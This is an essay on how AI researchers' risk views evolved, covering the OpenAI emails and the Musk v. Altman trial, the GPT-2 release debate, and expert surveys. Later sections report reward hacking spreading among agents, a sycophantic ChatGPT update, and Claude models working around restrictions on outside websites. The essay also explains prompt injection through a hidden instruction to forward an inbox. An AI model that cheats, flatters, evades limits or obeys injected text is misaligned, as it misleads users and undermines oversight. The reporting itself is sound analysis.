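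One of his arguments was about errors. A language model writes its answers piece by piece. If every piece has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, the chance that an answer of n pieces stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of getting each piece of an answer wrong, an answer of 500 pieces has a less than 1% chance of being right. But this holds only if the model cannot recover from a mistake. Since 2024, companies have trained models to check their work and go back when they find a mistake, and these models now write proofs many pages long.

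In 2024 LeCun also compared the text used to train language models with what a small child sees. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried some 20 million bytes per second to the brain. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly 50 times as much data as the text used to train the largest models at the time. He concluded that people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it, and that machines will have to learn in a similar way. Critics replied that most of what the eye sees is repetitive and that blind children also grow up intelligent. Robots have progressed more slowly than chatbots, which is better evidence for his view than this comparison.

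Some of Yann LeCun's forecasts about language models have been wrong. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that if you push a table, the objects on it move too, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He was more accurate at NIPS in 2016, when he said that if intelligence were a cake, most of it would be learning without labels, with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Companies later trained chatbots much like this. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, Facebook's parent company, to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment.

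LeCun still thinks it is too early to work on the control problem. In May 2024 he wrote that before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people, they need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, by improving the design over many years. The AI he wants to build would plan its actions to achieve an objective, within limits its designers set. Russell worried about very similar machines, so if LeCun's company succeeds, a great deal will depend on how good those limits are.

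He has changed his timeline slightly. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer, so his estimate overlaps with Bengio's range. The two now disagree more about what such a machine would be like and how hard it would be to fix than about when it might arrive.

In 2023 Andrew Ng talked to Hinton and other worried researchers to try to understand their views. He agreed with Hinton that it would help if AI scientists could reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had. But he found the accounts of how AI might kill everyone too vague to assess. In a statement for US senators that December, he said he could not prove that AI would never do so, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not attract hostile aliens.

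As an experiment, he also gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people were the main cause of them. GPT-4 never called the function, however he worded the request, and instead suggested measures such as a publicity campaign. This is reasonable evidence against the simplest fear, that a machine will follow an instruction with no idea of what people would object to. It is much less informative about a system that understands people's wishes but pursues something else, because such a system would also pass an obvious test.

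Ng also had a political reason for speaking out. He said that some large companies were encouraging fears of extinction because strict licensing would hurt competitors that give their models away. That could explain some corporate statements, but not those of Hinton, who had left Google, or Bengio, who worked at a university. Ng has financial interests too, since he invests in AI start-ups and sells courses.

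In 2015 Ng suggested that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. By 2024 he was saying that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can was still many decades away, perhaps longer. In early 2026 he proposed a test for such AI, in which a judge gives it several days of unfamiliar work at a computer, such as training for a call centre and then taking calls, and compares its performance with a skilled professional's. His 2015 remark was about AI's dangers and the later ones were about its abilities, so it isn't clear that he has changed his mind, though it is hard to imagine him proposing such a test in 2015.

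### Researchers who were worried all along

Some researchers had much less to explain because their views had changed little. In 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he gave the same figure in an interview in 2023. He said he had first arrived at roughly that date around 2001, though the 2011 forecast can't confirm that.

Paul Christiano had to answer whether his safety research had made things worse. His method of training AI on human preferences had helped make ChatGPT a success. In January 2023 he argued that it had probably sped up AI only slightly, since the method was simple and others would soon have tried something like it. He also thought safety researchers had needed to try it before they could move on to harder problems. Hinton excused himself in much the same way. Both excuses are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.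 In November 2026 both men spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *'Sock puppets'* (Shivaune Field, 2026) describes their shared warning that the time left to solve alignment is shrinking fast.

Researchers who had concentrated on present harms also saw little reason to change their views. Timnit Gebru wrote after the 2016 NIPS conference that she was worried about groupthink and arrogance in the AI community, not about machines taking over the world. When the letter calling for a pause appeared in March 2023, she and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper replied that it ignored people whom AI companies were already harming. Joy Buolamwini wrote in her 2023 book, *Unmasking AI*, that a system does not need superintelligence to kill someone, and gave the example of faulty pedestrian detection in self-driving cars.

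Critics of large language models also had a personal grievance. When Gebru lost her job at Google over the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, Hinton, who worked there at the time, did not publicly take her side. When CNN asked him about this in 2023, he said that her concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Many people had paid little attention to these critics until someone as famous as Hinton resigned over the models.

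### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

The best check on researchers' later recollections is years of emails from OpenAI's founders, which became evidence in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said they had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. OpenAI (2024) had already published some of the emails, and Hayden Field lists many of the others in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

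The main correspondents were Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the only leading machine learning researcher among them. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it did not sound "super hard" to get AI to understand concepts, and that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever disagreed, telling Musk that several problems were unsolved, that the field was doing "pretty badly with language", and that it lacked key ideas. He added that large clusters of computers were useful but less important than ideas.

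By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about the importance of computing power. He wrote in June that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. In July he wrote that the earliest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. He still thought that several key ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they had enough computing power. The emails show that he was less sure of scaling in early 2016, although people often remember him as having always believed in it, and his 2014 NIPS talk supports that view.

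The July email also contained some predictions that nobody expected the public to check.

| Sutskever's prediction in July 2017 | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | August 2017 | Still no complete solution |
| Robotics is completely solved | 2020 | Not by the end of 2026 |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | 2020 | Done several years late |
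| AI consistently wins programming competitions | 2020 | Done around 2025 |
| There are convincing chatbots | 2020 | Arguably GPT-3 in 2020, certainly ChatGPT in 2022 |

He thought that within as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might have enough computing power to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), given the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. That implied AGI as early as 2023 to 2025, whereas the typical researcher in the 2016 survey predicted 2061. He also thought less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough. He expected the breakthrough to come from agents competing with one another in simulated worlds, but most of the progress came from predicting text.

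Sutskever's July email also requested money. It asked for more than eight times as many graphics processors and argued that OpenAI could win with them, so he had a reason to sound confident. The 2016 email is better evidence of what he believed, because in it he was telling his main funder something unwelcome. Brockman's January 2018 email has the same problem as the July one. He wrote that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years, which it did not do.

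OpenAI's founders worried at least as much about who would control AGI as about whether anyone could control it. They were all afraid that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would build it first. In June 2015 Altman proposed a laboratory that would build the first AGI and use it for "individual empowerment", with five people, including himself and Musk, deciding difficult cases. Musk agreed. That November Altman planned to require board approval before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity.

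In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that a charity could not raise enough money and discussed setting up a company. Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him the plan could give him absolute control over AGI, and that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They also questioned Altman's motives and admitted that the prospect of financial return had influenced their own decisions. They compared this failing to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because "they don't really believe that they'll build AGI". Bengio later gave a similar explanation for his own neglect of AI safety.

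These emails do not quite match what the founders later said in court. Brockman testified that the mission had always been his first goal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). Musk testified that he had deliberately made OpenAI a charity for the public good. He did propose an independent non-profit in November 2015, but in the same month he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better.

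According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk also said OpenAI came about because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival ahead of AI's. Musk's biographer dates that argument to 2013, while *The New York Times* dates it to 2015. The emails from 2015 at least confirm that Musk was alarmed about Google at the time.

Private papers can mislead too, because lawyers choose which passages to quote, and some of the emails have long blacked-out sections. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge quoted from Brockman's personal notes when she sent the case to trial. OpenAI complained that Musk had picked out snippets that meant something different in context. OpenAI had also been selective when it published some of Musk's emails in 2024.

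Russell was an expert witness for Musk, paid $5,000 an hour. He testified about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who became psychotic, and about the danger of a race in which the first company to build AGI takes a growing lead. In 2014 he had written almost entirely about badly chosen objectives. His worries had broadened, though what he discussed in court also depended on the lawyers' questions. The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence".

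On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (WNYC, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court therefore did not decide whose account of the founding was right. Musk said he would appeal.

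### The researchers nobody interviewed

Hinton and Bengio attracted attention because they were famous and had changed their minds. Little-known researchers would not have made the news, whether or not their views had changed between 2015 and 2023. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award split two to one, but they are too small a sample to show how opinion divided among thousands of researchers.

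The AI Impacts surveys are a better guide to the views of researchers in general. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when Hinton and Bengio changed their views, respondents' combined forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. But the median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change, and fewer of them put it at 10% or more. Unlike Bengio, then, researchers in general did not become more afraid when they came to expect human-level AI sooner.

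## Which worries carried over to generative AI and which were new

Machine learning researchers had their first big public argument about a text generator in February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. They argued about fake news, who should have access to powerful models, and whether companies exaggerate dangers for publicity. People still argue about all three. But hardly anyone in the 2010s mentioned some of the problems that generative AI has since caused.

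### The argument over GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. It gave other researchers a technical paper and a model less than a tenth the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong.

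*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, reconstructs how OpenAI reached this decision. A senior employee recalled people saying that OpenAI should not release the model before the American elections of November 2018. The same employee had used it to write false stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and was alarmed by how good they were. The decision was also partly symbolic, because OpenAI's staff wanted the field to get used to withholding models before anyone built a really dangerous one. They knew that Google was working on similar systems, and wanted to set the terms of the debate first.

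Many researchers were annoyed. GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published the year before, and some thought the company was being secretive to get attention. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies, according to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator?* Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, said the risks were still very far away.

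A more serious objection was that secrecy would stop the wrong people. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that building a copy would cost about $50,000, and perhaps twice as much after some trial and error. OpenAI had trained the previous model on eight processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so training it in a month would take 80 processors, or ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each. A government that wanted to interfere in an election could easily afford this, but most students could not. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long run.

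Howard was undecided at first, but a few days later he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing and explained it badly. He compared the delay to the computer security practice of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details. According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, people who worked on AI policy mostly agreed with him.

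Hugh Zhang of Stanford made the fullest case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear bombs, which kill people whether or not they have heard of them, from deceptive ones such as faked photographs, which work best on people who don't know that photographs can be faked. Stalin could deceive people by removing his enemies from pictures because few suspected it, whereas Photoshop has done fairly little harm because everyone knows about it. Zhang concluded that the best protection against text generators was to make them widely known. His argument is good for crude fakes but weaker for a fraudulent email that seems to come from a colleague, and a public that distrusts everything will also distrust true reports.

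Other groups soon built similar models. In about two months in the spring of 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. Readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that not releasing such models was the greatest danger, because defenders could not study them. He still held back the largest version for a few months, though he gave it to researchers who emailed him. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had copied GPT-2 and would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Students at Brown University did publish a copy. Shevlane estimated that OpenAI had delayed public access to a model of this kind by four to seven months.

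OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had some evidence about the risk. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half the size, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training could make GPT-2 write white supremacist or jihadist propaganda. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that OpenAI had monitored public forums, where the people who discussed misusing the model showed little technical skill. They acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

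OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of GPT-2's text, but warned that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 articles come from GPT-2, and the detector also correctly identifies 95% of the human-written ones, it catches 95 of the GPT-2 articles but wrongly flags 495 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged articles are by people. Teachers who have used such software on students' essays have had the same problem.

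The critics were probably right that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. OpenAI was right that later models would raise the same question more seriously, but withholding a model works only while it stays secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022 its makers at first offered it only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

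### Harms that researchers listed before ChatGPT

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) laid some of the groundwork for OpenAI's decision. Its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and several others from OpenAI, as well as researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. Stuart Russell had worried about a machine whose objective differs from what its user wants, whereas Brundage and colleagues worried about machines that do exactly what a criminal or dictator wants. They pointed out that a drone that delivers packages is not very different from one that delivers explosives.

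"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covered attacks on computers, on people and property, and on politics. One example was fraudulent email. A criminal normally has to choose between sending a crude message to millions of people and researching a few victims carefully, but AI might make it easy to send each of those millions a different, convincing message. The paper also discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing their work, but left the question open. A year later Miles Brundage, the lead author, was at OpenAI and helped decide how to release GPT-2.

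"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google, appeared in March 2021. Emily Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to what they mean. Readers assume that somebody means what a fluent text says, so they may trust it too much. Bender and her colleagues also criticised the training data. GPT-2 had learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two thirds of American Reddit users were men. A very large collection of text can still represent a fairly narrow group of people. They also objected to the energy that large models used and to how much of the field's effort was going into them.

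The claim about meaning has been a poor guide to what language models can do, since later models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the warnings about trust and data do not depend on that claim. For example, a fluent mistake can mislead a reader whether or not the system understands anything.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) gave the most complete list of risks from before ChatGPT. It described 21 risks and marked each as already observed or only anticipated. They included discrimination, leaks of private information, bad medical and legal advice, cheaper disinformation, personalised fraud, help with writing malicious code, and damage to creative work. The paper also warned that users might rely too heavily on a chatbot because it seemed human. Journalists have reported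 examples of most of these since 2023.

Weidinger and colleagues finished their list of risks in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They deliberately left out superintelligence and any risk that depended on abilities several years away. This made the list more reliable but limited it mainly to harms from what a model writes. Companies have since enabled models to use websites and run programs, so some of the control researchers' older worries have become relevant again.

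### Old worries and their present-day counterparts

OpenAI's boat, which circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race, was reward hacking, and language models now do similar things. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

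The boat is only a loose precedent for this, because it found its loophole by trial and error and had no information about what its designers wanted. A language model can usually describe the task its user had in mind, so less of its cheating comes from misunderstanding the task. The five problems listed in 2016 also did not include agents that learn to cheat from one another.

A closer match is the problem that people reward what pleases or convinces them, which is not always what they need. In 2017 a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because people rewarded whatever looked right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

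Unintended side effects, which earlier researchers described in imaginary offices, have also occurred on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside sites, including some run by US government agencies. Fortune reported that month that in one case a model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

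The 2016 robot broke a vase because its objective did not mention vases, but in most of Anthropic's cases the model met a restriction and worked around it. Adding a rule would solve the robot's problem but not necessarily Claude's. Some of the incidents happened during testing, so they also resemble the example of the robot that might put a wet mop into a socket while experimenting.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, is a recent counterpart to "Gender Shades". They asked ChatGPT to write and assess CVs, and found that it portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men and gave the highest ratings to older men. This bias is harder to detect than the face classifiers' mistakes, which anyone could check against a photograph, because an imaginary CV has no right answer and the pattern appears only when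 someone compares thousands of CVs. Because the applicants were invented, the experiment does not show how many real applicants lose jobs.

The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in November 2026 in *1m+ missing jobs*. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Andrew Ng had expected AI to threaten clerical work, so he was right about the kind of job, but AI is only a possible cause of the gap. Interest rates or earlier over-hiring may explain part of it. Ng had also imagined truck drivers losing their jobs to AI, which has mostly not happened yet.

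### What the 2010s largely missed

Researchers in the 2010s often pictured advanced AI with a body. Amodei and colleagues' main example was a cleaning robot, and Brundage and colleagues imagined one that carried a bomb into a ministry. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected robots to match shop staff at folding laundry before a program could write a good school essay, but general-purpose language systems came first by several years. Researchers noticed this before the decade ended. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it listed writing assistants and better dialogue systems among the likely uses. But by then researchers had spent years designing experiments about boxes, vases and lava, and much less time studying what a machine might do through conversation.

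Few researchers expected people to confide in machines on a large scale. The research priorities attached to the 2015 open letter dealt with privacy, weapons and driverless cars, but not with lonely people who talk to software. That summer, *The New York Times* described how millions of young Chinese people were already exchanging messages with Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice, many of them because they wanted sympathy. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues did list the exploitation of users' trust among the risks of language models.

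In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million users each week. This does not mean that ChatGPT harmed them, and some may have had nobody else to talk to. But a company that handles this many of these conversations has responsibilities that few machine learning researchers had considered. In the spring of 2026, 68.4% of the experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years.

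Before generative AI, researchers discussed whether training data was biased or private, and IBM's use of Flickr photographs drew complaints about consent in 2019. But researchers seldom asked whether they owed anything to the people whose writing and pictures they used. OpenAI explained that GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages, but did not list the rights of the people who wrote them among its concerns. Lawyers paid more attention to the issue. Later in 2019 OpenAI told the US Patent and Trademark Office that training on copyrighted work was legal, and that uncertainty about this was costly for developers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful but that keeping pirated copies was not.

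The least expected problem was probably prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise their email, and one message from a stranger contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to them. The model receives the request and the emails as one long piece of text, and nothing in that text reliably separates the user's instructions from anyone else's, so it may follow the stranger's instruction. In 2025 security researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak company data in roughly this way, and Microsoft fixed the fault.

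There were some early hints that text could take control of a model from its user. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford added irrelevant sentences to passages in a reading test, which cut the average score of 16 systems from 75% to 36%. The added sentences caused errors but contained no instructions. In 2019 Solaiman and colleagues warned that GPT-2 was vulnerable to "malicious prompts and context forcing", and that designers of future products would have to allow for this. They were thinking mainly of users who would try to make a model write something offensive. None of the 21 risks in DeepMind's 2021 list was about text taking control of a model from its user. The problem matters most when a model can take actions, and models at that time could do little except write.

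### How experts now rank the risks

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Two years later, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk to look five years ahead and choose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. The table shows the top five from each survey.

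| Researchers who called it a substantial or extreme concern, 2023 | Specialists who put it in their top three, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, 86% | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
| Manipulation of public opinion, 79% | Concentration of power, 23.5% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, 73% | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% |
| Authoritarian control of populations, 73% | Loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6% |
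| Worse economic inequality, 71% | Dangerous capabilities, 21.6% |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable, because respondents in 2023 could be very concerned about every risk, while those in 2025 could choose only three. If the specialists had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Even the top risk received only about twice that, so the specialists did not agree on a single main danger.

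The lists still have much in common. Most entries are about people using AI to deceive, attack or control others, as Brundage and colleagues had feared in 2018. Russell's worry about a powerful system with the wrong goals was one of the 11 developments in 2023, and ranked seventh by the share of researchers who called it an extreme concern, just behind bias. The two developments about machines taking nearly all the jobs ranked ninth and eleventh.

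The high ranking of false information does not show that it has done the most damage. Grace and colleagues note that respondents may have called something concerning because it was likely or because it would be terrible, and false information is plainly likely. After the 2024 elections, Meta said that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified on politics and social topics. However, Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers may miss good fakes.

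Saeri and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking experts for probabilities. In three rounds between September and November 2025, they used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. The experts gave misaligned AI about 17%, or 9% if companies and governments took reasonable precautions.

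These are startling numbers, and there are good reasons to doubt them. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this sort of calculation because the risks overlap, so one disaster might count under several headings. But judging by the result, the experts do not seem to have checked whether their separate answers made sense together. The threshold was also lower than it sounds, because either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss met it, and the loss is far easier to imagine. Each expert rated only the risks they specialised in, and people tend to specialise in dangers they already take seriously. The study is therefore better evidence of which risks specialists consider worst than of how likely any of them is.

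### Which disagreements remain

Experts still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel, which includes AI scientists, company leaders, policy researchers and economists, about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercial system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

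The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that no such system appears this century. With that chance included, an expert with these views would reach an overall probability of 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall date is about 2057. Respondents to the 2016 survey had given 2061 for a harder standard that included physical work. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and some members may have changed their minds since.

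Severin Field investigated the reasons for such differences in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people, mostly academic researchers. He found two clusters of opinion. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its users could control. They tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Oren Etzioni and Russell would already have known both positions in 2014.

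Many respondents did not know the arguments well. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", Russell's point that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, or had only heard the name. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggested that a lack of knowledge explained some of the scepticism.

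Ignorance of the safety arguments probably explains only a little of the disagreement about catastrophic risks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that these risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship that Field had attended, and people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also gave respondents a short text to read, and some got Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*. Respondents found Russell more convincing than the other authors, but hardly anyone's opinions changed. If ignorance were the main cause, reading the argument should have changed more minds.

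In the 2010s researchers argued about whether the control of advanced AI was worth studying at all, but that dispute has largely ended. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slowed progress and wasted time. Yet 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about. At least 19% must have agreed with both this statement and the one about catastrophic risks, if nearly everyone answered both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that less capable systems could cause.

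The debate is now more about whether to slow AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei, who had co-written the 2016 paper on accidents and now ran Anthropic, called for a slowdown that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

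That kind of delay depends on competitors waiting too, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-2. In 2019 a student with enough computing power could copy the model. Training a leading model now costs so much that only a few companies and governments can do it, so fewer parties would have to agree. But those companies compete for customers and investors, and the governments compete with one another, so each has more to lose by waiting than a student did.
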